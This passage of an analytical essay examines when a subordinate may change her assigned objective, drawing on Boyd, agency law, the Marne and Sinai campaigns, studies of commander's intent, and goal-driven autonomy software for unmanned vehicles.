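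The objection still partly holds. No commander can list every limit that matters to him, and the word "reasonable" covers the rest only if he and the captain have similar ideas of what is reasonable. Serving a purpose is therefore never enough to authorise an act. Permission for a new goal has to come from the seventh premise, because the sixth can only rule goals out.

### Boyd's contract and the law of agency

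John Boyd, an American air force colonel and influential theorist of fast-moving warfare, offered one account of that permission. In the briefings collected as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he described the German idea of a mission as a contract. The subordinate agrees to make his actions serve what his superior wants to accomplish, and the superior agrees to leave him wide freedom over how. The subordinate may first challenge the mission if he thinks it is impossible or the resources offered are inadequate. Once they agree on what is achievable, the superior has a right to expect him to do it.

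Read strictly, this contract covers only the choice of means. If the captain's commander wants her to capture the bridge, going to the ford breaks the contract, but if the aim is to stop the reinforcements, the ford is only a different way of doing it. Boyd has the subordinate agree to serve the superior's intent, which favours the second reading, though he does not discuss a subordinate who drops the assigned objective. Slightly East of New's *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods*, from a blog devoted to Boyd's ideas, is more explicit. It says a commander assigning a mission should ask whether this subordinate has the character to see it through, "even to change it without orders" if the intent requires that, and should set the latitude to match. On this account, the same written order may give an experienced captain more authority than a new one.

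"Contract" is a slightly misleading word for the two officers' arrangement. The captain can object to her mission but can't refuse it, and her commander can change the terms halfway through without her consent. The *Auftrag* in *Auftragstaktik* is normally a task or commission that one person gives another. The blog traces the term to a German word for "contract", but the usual word for that is *Vertrag*.

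Agency is a closer fit. The agent and the principal both consent to the relationship, but the agent then acts under the principal's control and has to obey his lawful instructions. He can ordinarily revoke her authority whenever he likes, regardless of what they agreed. (She can also resign, which the captain can't do in the middle of a battle.)

According to the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes "in accordance with the principal's manifestations" that the principal wishes her to act that way. A manifestation is anything that the principal uses to communicate his wishes, including conduct. For the captain, it could be the order itself, the doctrine both officers work under, or the commander's habit of praising officers who changed their objectives on exercises.

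Her belief must be reasonable but need not be correct. If she knows what her commander means by a word, she is bound by that meaning even if the word could have a wider one. Her belief must also rest on something he communicated, not just on her impression of his character. The comparison has limits, because the Restatement is mostly about commercial and legal dealings, and commercial agents do not face court-martial. It does show that a legal system can authorise people to act on inferences about someone's purposes while limiting which inferences they may act on.

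### Delegation, presumed consent and good results

A captain at the ford might defend her decision by saying that her commander had delegated it to her, that he would have agreed if she had asked, or that it worked.

A subordinate who sets her own goal can best defend it by showing that her commander delegated that choice to her. He can do so in the order, aloud when she briefs her plan back to him, or through doctrine they both know. Delegation can also be tacit. Pigeau and McCann (2002), in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, point out that workers can cripple a business by doing only what their written duties prescribe, since most businesses depend on staff to solve small problems that no rule covers. A commander who has relied on such help for years has arguably agreed to it without saying so. But this help mostly involves choosing means, and it would be a stretch to infer from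 it a general permission to replace objectives.

The second defence doesn't show that the commander agreed, though it sounds respectful of the commander's wishes. Suppose a man would have sold his car for £5,000 if anyone had asked. A stranger who leaves the money on his doorstep and drives the car away has still taken it, because the owner never decided to sell. If the stranger had asked, the owner could also have set conditions, as the captain's commander could have.

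Agency law sets strict conditions on a related kind of consent. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent using his property for her own ends, but only if she deals with him in good faith and tells him the facts that would affect his judgment. He must also consent to a particular act, or to a specified type of act that both could expect in the ordinary course of the work. Consent that the agent only imagines doesn't count, because she has disclosed nothing to him. The rule also suggests that permission given in advance is more useful when it is specific. For example, "change the objective if the bridge is down" gives the captain clearer authority than "do whatever seems best".

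Presumed consent seems most convincing where nothing has been delegated. Suppose the captain serves in an army with no tradition of initiative, her commander is dead, and the trucks are crossing. She may well be right to go to the ford, and a fair superior would thank her for it. But she would be acting on her own judgment, and if it went badly she could not claim to have acted on someone else's authority.

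Delegation and presumed consent call for different evidence. To claim delegation, the captain has to point to something her commander said or did, whereas she can base a claim of presumed consent on any belief about him, including the belief that he is a bold man who would have loved the idea. This difference separates the two defences even though interpreting any delegation also means estimating what the commander would want. Officers often estimate badly.

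The third defence fails for the same reason that victory at Tannenberg could not excuse François. Her commander can approve afterwards, and in law a principal who ratifies an act can give it the same effect as prior authorisation. But the authority then comes from his approval, which he may withhold after a success or grant after a failure. The Prussian General Staff more or less granted it after the botched attack at Missunde.

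### Who should get the permission

A delegation can be genuine and still be a mistake. Pigeau and McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, describe a person's capacity for command by three quantities. Competency covers physical, intellectual, emotional and social skills. Authority is partly legal, assigned by law and regulations, and partly personal, earned from colleagues. Responsibility is the officer's willingness to answer for that authority and a sense of obligation to the mission.

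They want the three to rise together. If a captain has plenty of authority but will not answer for how she uses it, they call this "dangerous command". If she feels responsible for the purpose but lacks the power to pursue it, they call it "ineffectual command". Their example of the second is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the United Nations force in Rwanda. The captain would be in a similar position, on a smaller scale, if her commander held her responsible for stopping the trucks but forbade her to leave the bridge. Low authority with low responsibility is at least balanced, and suits a recruit. Horn similarly says that mission command does not suit everyone, and that junior or inexperienced people may lack the training for it.

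On their account a superior cannot create responsibility alone. He can write out everything for which the captain is accountable, but until she accepts it her side of the arrangement is missing. The seven premises leave this out. They mention only what the commander agreed to, while Boyd's contract and the law of agency both require agreement from the subordinate as well. (Pigeau and McCann also put automated weapons in the dangerous category, because a machine can't accept responsibility.)

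Pigeau and McCann's model is a proposal about how the quantities should fit together. They had only begun to collect data when they published it, and they give no way to measure whether a particular captain's authority is in balance. The model is more useful to a commander deciding how much authority to delegate than to a tribunal deciding whether he had delegated it.

### Dayan's brigades in Sinai

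Suppose all seven premises hold for every company in the battalion. Three captains see trucks at the ford, each reasonably decides that her own objective no longer serves its purpose, and all three take their companies to the ford. Each had the authority to move, but together they have left the road to the town open to the enemy.

Boyd conceded that his contract describes what one superior and one subordinate owe each other, and offers no way to harmonise the actions of many. His remedy was the *Schwerpunkt*, a German term for the focus of the main effort. If everyone knows which unit is making the main effort, the others can choose objectives that help it. He also relied on a shared outlook, and quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt, who credited it to officers having exactly the same training. That condition is hard for an army to meet when it expands quickly or fights alongside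 allies.

Moshe Dayan, Israel's chief of staff, tried something close to pure delegation when Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula in 1956. By his own account, he could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map, give him an axis of advance and 48 hours, and tell him not to signal for more men or vehicles, because there were none. The commander was to report only his progress. This left Dayan with almost no influence over the battle. Once, a whole brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. He concluded that with so much improvisation and such weak control, his army's "capacity for misadventure" was limitless.

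Dayan's testimony is somewhat credible because he was criticising a system he had run himself. Time's *Books 100 Hours*, a review of his diary of the campaign, reports that his frankness about his own army's errors infuriated many Israelis. Still, Israel overran most of Sinai in about a week, so it could tolerate the confusion against that opponent.

Dayan gave his brigade commanders the freedom they used, but he failed to arrange for them to help one another. The coordination objection therefore applies mainly to careless delegation, and a commander can meet much of it by naming a main effort and making subordinates tell their neighbours before they move. The objection also affects how the captain should interpret her own permission, because a commander who has fitted several companies into one plan has presumably not authorised any of them to wreck the others' part in it.

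Taking the freedom away also causes problems. Pigeau and McCann cite the historian Martin van Creveld's description of the Vietnam War, in which a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead in helicopters, one above another.

At least one failure in Sinai followed a narrow order rather than a generous one. Weapons and Warfare recounts that headquarters told the paratroop commander Ariel Sharon not to advance into the Mitla Pass. He asked again, and a staff officer allowed him to send only a patrol, provided it avoided fighting. Sharon's "patrol" included at least a dozen half-tracks and three tanks. It ran into an Egyptian ambush and lost dozens of men. This popular account may be embroidered, but if the column was anything like that size, Sharon was using a broad meaning of "patrol" when he knew his superiors meant a narrow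 one. An agent who did that would have no authority under the Restatement.

### Hentsch at the Marne

By early September 1914, a gap of about thirty miles had opened in the German right wing in France, between the First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, and the Second, under Karl von Bülow. British and French troops were moving into it. The chief of the general staff was Helmuth von Moltke, nephew and namesake of the man who had shaped Prussian doctrine. He was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from the First Army.

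On 8 September Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an intelligence officer on his staff, to visit five army headquarters by car. The next day Hentsch ordered the First Army to retreat, in the name of the Supreme Command, while part of it was attacking. He was never court-martialled, although a rumour later spread in Germany that he had been tried and shot for it. People have argued ever since about whether he had the authority to give the order.

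Moltke never wrote down his instructions to Hentsch. The historian Holger Herwig notes, in a chapter reproduced on the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), that the two men held their last conversation alone and neither made notes. The only document from the time is a report Hentsch wrote a week later. All other evidence comes from later statements, which differ about how much Moltke had delegated.

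The narrowest grant of authority to Hentsch is in the findings of an inquiry he had requested, which Erich Ludendorff signed in May 1917. *The Scapegoat of the Battle of the Marne, 1914* (Edmonds, 1922) prints the findings in full. Hentsch was to bring back a clear picture of the situation. He could give binding orders only if the right wing had already begun to move back, in which case he was to direct the movement so that it closed the gap, with the First Army heading for Soissons if possible.

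Hentsch claimed more in a statement quoted in an abridgement of the article, *The Hentsch Inquiry* (2024). He wrote that Moltke had charged him to order a general retreat "in case of necessity" and had expressly given him full powers. Gerhard Tappen, the head of operations, recalled that the discussion at headquarters had stressed holding on and avoiding any move to the rear. But he did not say that this was part of Hentsch's instructions, and other German generals doubted his account.

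Most of the seven premises hold up reasonably well. Moltke had authority over the armies and wanted his right wing intact. Hentsch had just visited the other headquarters and knew far more than Moltke about the wing as a whole, though less than the First Army's staff about its own battle. He could not usefully ask for instructions because, according to Edmonds, wireless messages took eight to twelve hours to get through, so a question and its answer would have taken at least sixteen hours. Whether retreat was the best way to serve the purpose is still debatable. The question of authority depends almost entirely on the seventh premise.

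If the inquiry's version is right, Hentsch's authority over the First Army depended on whether a retreat had already begun. Bülow decided early on 9 September to take the Second Army back, and did so independently, the inquiry found. But Hentsch had spent the night at Bülow's headquarters, had gone through the options with him and his staff, and agreed with the decision. If he talked Bülow into it, he helped bring about the retreat that gave him his authority. It would be as if the captain had permission to change her objective if the bridge was down, and then blew it up herself. Edmonds thinks Bülow made up his own mind, and points out that the French had broken through one of Bülow's divisions the night before and driven it back. This is plausible, though much of the evidence comes from generals with reputations to protect.

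Accounts of Hentsch's visit to the First Army also conflict. According to the army's war diary, Hentsch insisted on retreat over the objections of its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl. Hentsch recalled that Kuhl met him in the village street and said that if the Second Army was going back, the First could not stay. Hentsch also reported that the First Army's left wing already had orders to withdraw. Edmonds prefers Hentsch's version, partly because, according to Hentsch, the First Army's staff wrote up the visit only the next day. If Hentsch's version is right, he was directing a retreat that had already started in both armies.

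Custom also counts in Hentsch's favour. In the war of 1870–71, staff officers from supreme headquarters could explain orders to the armies and, if necessary, issue them in the chief's name. On 5 September 1914 Hentsch had told the First Army that it need not hurry to carry out an order to turn and face Paris. Moltke sent him out again three days later. In agency law terms, sending him again looks like conduct from which Hentsch could reasonably infer that Moltke trusted him to interpret orders on the spot.

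The inquiry cleared Hentsch of exceeding his authority and left it to historians to decide whether the retreat had been necessary. It was right to separate these questions, since whether the retreat was necessary does not settle whether he had the authority to order it. The finding is open to doubt, because Moltke had died in 1916 and could not contradict it, and *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* still calls his spoken directive ambiguous and the extent of Hentsch's authority unclear. Hentsch probably did have authority to direct a retreat that was already under way. There is much less support for his wider claim that he, a lieutenant colonel, could decide whether the German armies should retreat at all.

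## How often subordinates read the intent correctly

The case for letting the captain leave the bridge depends on her being able to judge what her commander would want. Armies have relied on officers to do this for well over a century, but researchers have rarely measured how well they do it. The best-known attempt is a small American experiment from the 1990s.

### Four battalions and sixteen company commanders

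In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods tested four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. His four company commanders then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed them back to him. As far as they knew, the exercise was practice in writing orders.

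An investigator then wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the company from completing its mission, but it could still achieve what the battalion commander intended. In the second, the company had completed its mission more easily than expected, and its commander had to decide what to do next. These resemble the captain's two situations at the river, one with the bridge destroyed and the other with it already captured. Shattuck and Woods thought the battalion's statement of intent gave the company commanders enough guidance in both cases.

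Four battalion commanders each described how they expected their company commanders to respond. The company commanders then thought aloud on video, and each battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether the responses matched his intent. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 per cent, did.

Shattuck and Woods considered the count of 17 matches in 32 responses too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander stayed in place, as his superior wished, only because he had misread the report. In three others, the commander's decision differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior accepted it because the commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches in 32 responses, or 34 per cent.

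It makes more sense to remove the three coincidences than the three loose matches. An officer who does the right thing because he misread a report was lucky, but one who finds a different solution that satisfies his commander has arguably understood him well. Removing only the coincidences gives 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent.

The officers who matched their commander's intent started by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Those who failed to match the intent generally did not mention it. One wanted to reposition his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank. Others overlooked information about the enemy or refused to act until they knew more. Some stuck to their assigned mission even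 though a crisis in the next sector threatened the battalion's aims.

A mismatch could therefore mean that an officer had done too little. Some of these company commanders failed by sticking to orders that no longer made sense, whereas people who distrust initiative worry about subordinates who go off on their own. Shattuck and Woods don't report how many failures were of each kind, so nobody can read the 53 or 34 per cent as the success rate of officers who departed from their orders.

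The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer read their commander's intent better. This casts some doubt on the common belief that officers who know each other well need fewer words. According to Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent*, a commander's history with his subordinates is one of two main factors in how long and detailed his intent should be. But Shattuck studied only 16 company commanders, so a correlation weaker than about 0.5 would have been hard to tell from chance.

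The percentages are rough for the same reason. Even if the 32 responses were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 36 to 69 per cent on the lenient count, and from about 20 to 52 per cent on the strict one. The real uncertainty is larger, because each company commander answered twice and only four battalion commanders set the standard. The officers also took part in garrison, not in combat. The investigators deliberately chose situations in which the plan was no longer useful, so the results are weak evidence of how well officers understand orders that still fit.

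### Why a mismatch may do no harm

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, points out in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009) that the battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with the course of action they had in mind, rather than asking whether it fell within their intent. Some of the 15 responses they rejected might have met that broader standard.

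Suppose the captain's commander expects her to block the ford, and she blocks the road between the ford and the town because the ground by the river is too exposed. Her response doesn't match the one he expected, but the trucks still don't reach the town. She may even have chosen better than he would have, because she has seen the ground.

Shattuck and Woods's own theory supports Stewart here. They criticise statements of intent with a detailed "method" section, because it prescribes one path to the goal and doesn't help when something unforeseen blocks that path. They want the intent to define a range of acceptable solutions from which subordinates can choose freely. On that view, the three loose matches were successes. But Shattuck also hoped that subordinates would learn to respond as their commander would if he could see the situation as they do, which is a much stricter standard.

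The stricter standard is useful when other people are relying on a particular response. If the company on the captain's right has left the ford uncovered because everyone expects her to be there, her roadblock may leave that company open to attack, even though it protects the town. A mismatch is harmless if the new objective serves the purpose, respects the constraints and doesn't disrupt anyone else's plans. Comparing two answers isn't enough to judge this. In his chapter for Stouffer and Farley, Stewart describes a proposed test in which the superior would judge only whether a subordinate's orders use the available forces to best serve his intent. Its designers had not yet tried it.

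### What commanders write down

Some of the difficulty may come from the statement itself. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, collected 97 American statements of intent. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200.

Klein and his colleagues worked with military experts on 35 intent statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the Army's National Training Center. He concluded that a statement should have room for seven kinds of information. Batista (2008), in *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)*, quotes the question behind the list: what would you ask if you could interrogate the person giving the orders? The captain's commander might have answered as follows.

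- Purpose of the mission, meaning the higher-level goals. "We are cutting the town off so that brigade can take it."
- Objective, or an image of the desired outcome. "No enemy trucks on our side of the river."
- Sequence of the plan. "Artillery first, then your company moves."
- Rationale for the plan. "The map shows no other crossing that will take trucks."
- Key decisions. "You may have to choose between holding the bridge and blowing it up."
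- Anti-goals, or outcomes he does not want. "I don't want a long fight in the mill with civilians inside."
- Constraints and other considerations. "Nobody crosses to the far bank."

The rationale would be particularly useful to the captain. If she knows that her commander chose the bridge because he thought it was the only crossing, she can tell at once from the trucks at the ford that his plan is based on a mistake. Without the rationale, she has to guess why he wanted the bridge.

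Klein re-examined the 35 statements and found that only eight gave any higher-level goals. More than a third of their content described the plan, which the rest of the order already covered. Klein thought the exercises might be partly to blame, because they had no division or corps above the brigade to supply a higher purpose. Stewart suspects that American officers were also used to giving and receiving more detailed direction. He cites a survey that asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80 per cent of the British officers chose the intent and none chose the task, while about 40 per cent of the Americans chose the intent and 30 per cent the task. The samples are small, and the two groups may have meant different things by "intent". But if Klein's statements were typical, many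 captains have not been told the higher-level goals they would need when their own purpose fails.

A longer statement can also be less clear. Shattuck describes a brigade commander who took pride in his intent statements and wrote one that mostly gave instructions to individual units. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, the brigade commander answered with some frustration that if the battalion got this wrong, another unit would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably a better statement of intent than the written one.

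Rolls argues in *Commander's Intent Redux* that the Canadian army should remove the separate statement of intent from its orders, since it ought to be simple to express what a unit must do and why. In Shattuck's experiment, however, the officers who succeeded referred to the statement. This is weak evidence for keeping it, because good officers may read all of an order more carefully.

### Explicit and implicit intent

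Pigeau and McCann distinguish explicit intent from the implicit intent behind an order. Explicit intent is what a commander communicates openly, in written orders, conversation and answers to questions. Implicit intent is everything else the commander expects, values and takes for granted.

They draw explicit and implicit intent as a pyramid, with explicit intent as the small tip. Below it are three layers of implicit intent: personal expectations, from someone's own experience; military expectations, from doctrine and tradition; and cultural expectations, about matters such as right and wrong. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, in Stouffer and Farley, object that nobody has shown that the layers differ in influence in such an orderly way, and that the layers overlap, since armies are part of a culture. The distinction between explicit and implicit intent is still useful for working out what went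 wrong in Shattuck's experiment.

Shattuck found that some company and battalion commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay". They had the same explicit intent but interpreted it using different military expectations. The officers who would not move until they had more information may have misjudged how much uncertainty their commander would accept, which commanders seldom put in writing. An officer who never consulted the statement of intent missed what his commander had made explicit. The officer who tried to move his company when there was no time made a tactical error that he would have made even if he had understood his commander's intent perfectly.

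So a better-written intent could have prevented only some of these failures. To find out how many, Stewart suggests comparing each battalion order with the response its author expected, to see how much the company commanders had to supply for themselves. If the expected response is nowhere in the order, they needed implicit intent to work it out.

Explicit intent can also get lost on its way down the chain of command. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Colonel Bernd Horn, who then commanded a Canadian battalion, gave his company commanders detailed orders on preparing for whatever came next. He thought he had removed the ambiguity. Months later he saw the three lines that one platoon commander had passed on to his sections: no idea what was happening, be ready to move, and expect some kind of security task anywhere.

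### Later measurements

Later researchers have mostly studied headquarters staff, using tests that are easier to score. In Multinational Experiment 3, which Andrew Leggatt and Philip Farrell both analysed, more than 100 staff in several countries planned an operation over computer networks. On four days, they marked six statements about the commander's intent as true or false. The commander, an American Marine general, had helped write the statements.

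According to Stewart's review in Stouffer and Farley, subordinates judged statements about intent correctly 70 per cent of the time. That is much higher than Shattuck's result, but the organisers had written equal numbers of true and false statements, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Recognising a correct description of someone's intent is also easier than working out what to do about it. Those involved generally thought the statements did not test implicit intent enough.

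Leggatt found that participants from countries where English is not the first language scored lower than the others but were just as confident, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has read the intent correctly. Teams that worked closely with the commander did better than the rest only because they were better at rejecting false statements about his intent. All the teams were about equally good at recognising what he wanted.

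Stewart thinks this may be because commanders write about what they want and leave subordinates to infer what they don't want. Consistent with this, anti-goals were the least common of Klein's seven elements in the American statements, and 76 members of the Australian forces rated them the least important. Yet a subordinate choosing a new objective particularly needs to know what to avoid.

In Multinational Experiment 4, observers rated the staff of a headquarters in one building as understanding the commander's guidance better than a dispersed staff on five of six occasions. Both groups generally improved during the experiment. This suggests that contact and time help, even though Shattuck found no benefit from longer service. But in an American and Singaporean experiment, teams with more advanced command software scored worse on a true-or-false test like Leggatt's.

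In an Australian exercise in 2000, three subordinate commanders largely agreed about how to react to an event, but their superior disagreed with them. The sample was tiny, but the captain still should not assume she has read her commander correctly just because another captain has reached the same conclusion.

### When a guess is good enough to act on

Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of a mistake also shows how accurate a subordinate needs to be. Suppose that acting on a correct guess about the commander's intent gains 10 points, acting on a wrong one loses 10, and waiting for instructions yields 2. If the captain is right with probability *a*, acting is worth on average

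10*a* − 10(1 − *a*) = 20*a* − 10

This is more than 2 only if *a* is above 0.6, so she should act only if her chance of being right is above 60 per cent. None of the three counts from Shattuck's experiment is that high.

The result changes if some wrong guesses are harmless. Suppose half of them yield 2 points, the same as waiting. A wrong guess then loses 4 points on average instead of 10, and acting is better than waiting if the subordinate guesses right more than about 43 per cent of the time.

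| How the responses are counted | Share that matched | Value of acting if every mismatch costs 10 | Value of acting if half the mismatches are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 accepted by the battalion commanders | 53% | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Without the three coincidences | 44% | −1.3 | 2.1 |
| Without the coincidences and loose matches | 34% | −3.1 | 0.8 |

Waiting is worth 2 in every row. The points are invented, but they illustrate why Stewart's objection matters. If many of the rejected responses were within the commander's intent, even officers this inaccurate might do better by acting than by waiting.

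The harm done by waiting matters just as much. If trucks keep crossing while the captain waits, waiting might lose 4 points instead of gaining 2. Acting is then better if the captain reads the intent correctly more than 30 per cent of the time, even if every mistake loses the full 10. So the American rule that an officer unsure whether to call or act should act makes most sense when delay does serious harm.

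The captain's chance of reading the intent correctly depends on her situation, so she should not assume it equals an average from 16 other officers. When the bridge is in ruins and enemy trucks are driving through the ford, her commander's wishes are fairly obvious, so her chance is probably well above 60 per cent. It is lower when she already holds the bridge and is deciding whether to send a platoon elsewhere, because she has to guess how he would weigh one objective against another.

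### Backbriefs

Militaries usually try to prevent misunderstanding by having subordinates explain their understanding and plans before the operation starts. Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*, by a former American battalion commander, describes two such checks that go with the commander's intent. In a confirmation brief, straight after the order, the subordinate repeats what she thinks her commander wants and why. In a later backbrief, she explains how she plans to do it. Language-model agents can ask clarifying questions for a similar purpose.

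But the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had already briefed their orders back to their battalion commanders, and at best about half of their later responses matched. This suggests that an ordinary backbrief checks the wrong thing, since the captain can describe her attack on the bridge perfectly without knowing what her commander would want if the bridge were gone. It doesn't show that backbriefs are useless, because nobody ran the experiment without them.

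Shattuck and Woods recommend testing a subordinate's understanding with hypothetical situations. Her commander could ask what she will do if the bridge is down, if she takes it an hour early, or if the company on her right is in trouble. Shattuck also proposed a longer version as training. A battalion's second-in-command writes three to five reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded too quickly. He films the commander and each subordinate as they separately reason about what to do, and they all watch the tapes together. Because they discuss why they disagreed, they can discover that they define "delay" differently, which they would miss if they only compared decisions.

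Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried a simpler form of this with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, giving leaders a pocket-sized card for running "what if" discussions. Each leader spent 45 to 75 minutes taking his team through a tactical problem and a social one (the sample social problem is about a deployed soldier with marital trouble), and tried to show them what mattered to him. Afterwards, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire were closer to their leader's than before, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about his intent.

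The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the soldiers would make better decisions. There was no comparison group, so an hour of any conversation might have had the same effect. Some teams were real, but the researchers put others together for the day with randomly chosen leaders, who had no settled intent for anyone to learn. Orvis and colleagues also measured agreement on a questionnaire right after the discussion and did not give the soldiers a new situation in which the plan had failed, as Shattuck had.

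No commander can ask about everything that might go wrong, and each question takes time that the captain could use to prepare. A few well-chosen questions are still worth asking because they make part of the commander's implicit intent explicit.

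## Goal-driven autonomy in unmanned vehicles

A commander can ask his captain beforehand what she would do if the bridge were gone, and can often reach her by radio afterwards. Whoever sends out an underwater vehicle may have no contact with it for weeks once it dives. The vehicle's sonar gives only a rough picture of what is nearby. If something unexpected happens, the vehicle must either keep pursuing a goal that may no longer make sense or switch to another.

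Researchers at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory have spent more than a decade building software agents that can switch goals. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes their work. Goal reasoning is an agent's ability to think about and change its own goals, and goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is the group's simplest design for it. The operator supplies the first goal, and the agent may then form others that the operator never mentioned. Whether the captain's justification also covers such an agent depends largely on where those new goals come from.

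### The four steps of the cycle

A goal-driven autonomy (GDA) agent's planner works out a sequence of actions from the operator's goal, the current situation and a model of what each action does. For each action, it also produces an expectation, which describes what the agent should observe afterward. The agent then carries out the plan and repeats four steps.

1. Discrepancy detection. The agent compares what it observes with what the planner expected. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it has a discrepancy.
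2. Explanation. It looks for a cause that would account for the discrepancy, such as an event it did not see.
3. Goal formulation. From the discrepancy, the explanation and the current situation, it creates a new goal.
4. Goal management. It adds the new goal to the ones already waiting, chooses which to pursue next, and passes that one to the planner.

The captain at the river follows a similar process. She expects a standing bridge and sees rubble with trucks driving past it. She concludes that the enemy has found a ford, forms the goal of blocking it, and decides to do that before anything else.

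Each step can go wrong separately. If the tolerance is too tight, every gust or current produces a false alarm, and if it is too loose, the agent misses real trouble. The same observation can also call for different responses depending on its explanation. The captain would have no reason to block the ford if the trucks there belonged to a friendly supply column.

The design leaves open which algorithm performs each step and where the knowledge behind the third step should come from. In principle, designers could give an agent a table that lists the right goal for every situation. Aha calls that a degenerate case, because the agent would only be looking up answers. Goal reasoning is meant for settings too complicated for such a table. But the early agents relied on partial tables that their designers had written.

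### A survey vehicle in Chesapeake Bay

Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) tested GDA at sea on an Iver2, a small commercial vehicle that weighs about 19 kilograms and travels at up to 2 metres per second. The agent ran on a single-core processor on board. In a survey of the kind navies carry out when hunting for mines, the vehicle had three goals: reach a starting point, survey a fixed area in parallel lines, and return to where it was launched. Designers have good reason to make the return a goal of its own. In 2010 the U.S. Navy lost four underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, during a training exercise, and found them only after an intense search.

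During the survey, an unmanned surface vessel that the operator had not mentioned came into range. In some trials it made only engine noise, and in others it also sent out active sonar pings, which the researchers treated as a sign that it was hunting the survey vehicle. Aha describes what the agent did in each case.

Engine noise was a discrepancy because the plan had not predicted it. The agent attributed it to a vessel within range and formed no new goal, so the survey continued. Pings were also a discrepancy, but the agent concluded from them that a hostile vessel was nearby. A rule then produced a high-priority goal of reaching a "safe point", and the goal manager, which ranked goals by priority, put it first. The vehicle went to the safe point and circled there. When the pings stopped, the agent concluded that the hostile vessel had left and resumed the survey.

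The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water at the laboratory's Chesapeake Bay site, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. Six successes are encouraging but prove little about reliability, because a vehicle that failed 40 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing six trials in a row.

The surface vessel was also simulated, even in the sea trials. The vehicle moved through real water, but software supplied the sounds it was supposed to detect, already labelled as engine noise or pings. So the trials showed that the agent could run on a small vehicle and steer it in response to a new goal, but did not test whether it could recognise a hostile vessel. The agent's explanations were also rather simple, given that fishing boats use active sonar too and a hostile captain could switch his off and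 wait.

The agent also depends on what other software reports to it. In one test of GDA on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software estimated the vehicle's motion incorrectly, and the vehicle strayed well off course. The GDA agent received no report of this, so it had no discrepancy to explain.

The retreat is still fairly well justified, because the people who built the agent wrote a rule in advance that a pinged vehicle should withdraw. That rule is as specific as a battalion commander's order to a captain to take the ford if the bridge is down.

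But the vehicle did not infer the retreat from the purpose of the survey, because nobody had given it one. Suppose the operator wants a lane cleared of mines so that landing craft can reach a beach at dawn. Halfway along, the vehicle finds a sunken freighter blocking the lane to landing craft. The rest of the survey is now pointless, and the next lane would serve the landing just as well. A human diver who knew about the landing would probably check the next lane, but an agent with only the rules from the test would finish surveying the first one.

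The rule could also make the vehicle retreat when the operator would want it to continue. If a landing were planned for dawn, the operator might risk a 19-kilogram vehicle to finish the survey, but on a routine training day he would want it back. The designers chose one ranking for both cases. If the designers and the operator are different people, the agent may be acting on the designers' guess about what the operator wants.

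### ARTUE and the rules its designers wrote

The agent in Chesapeake Bay was adapted from ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced both ARTUE and the GDA framework in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. They tested ARTUE in command of a ship in the TAO Sandbox, a simulation for training the Navy's tactical action officers.

In the first of three test scenarios, the ship started with the goal of identifying the vessels around it, and then a submarine attacked without warning. ARTUE's planner tried to account for future events outside its control. When an event occurred that it had not predicted, the agent generated an explanation and used hand-written principles for that domain to turn the explanation into a goal. The goal manager ranked each goal by its fixed intensity level. Molineaux and colleagues reported that ARTUE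 performed well and that each component was necessary to the result.

*Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) reports that ARTUE also did better than two simpler agents in a later evaluation, from 2013. One agent made a single plan and stuck to it, while the other made new plans when the old ones failed but kept the initial goal. The comparison with the second agent is more interesting because it separates choosing a new goal from finding a new way to reach the old one. The result still isn't very surprising, since a ship that goes on identifying merchantmen during a submarine attack will do badly, and the same people had anticipated the attack and written the response.

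Paredes and Ruml doubt that agents need a separate process for reasoning about goals, and argue that goal reasoning is planning on several levels. They showed that an ordinary online planner, one that keeps planning as it acts, can easily handle scenarios that other researchers had used as evidence that goal reasoning was necessary. If a ship's planner already has the goal of identifying as many vessels as possible without the ship being sunk, fighting off a submarine is part of a good plan rather than a new goal.

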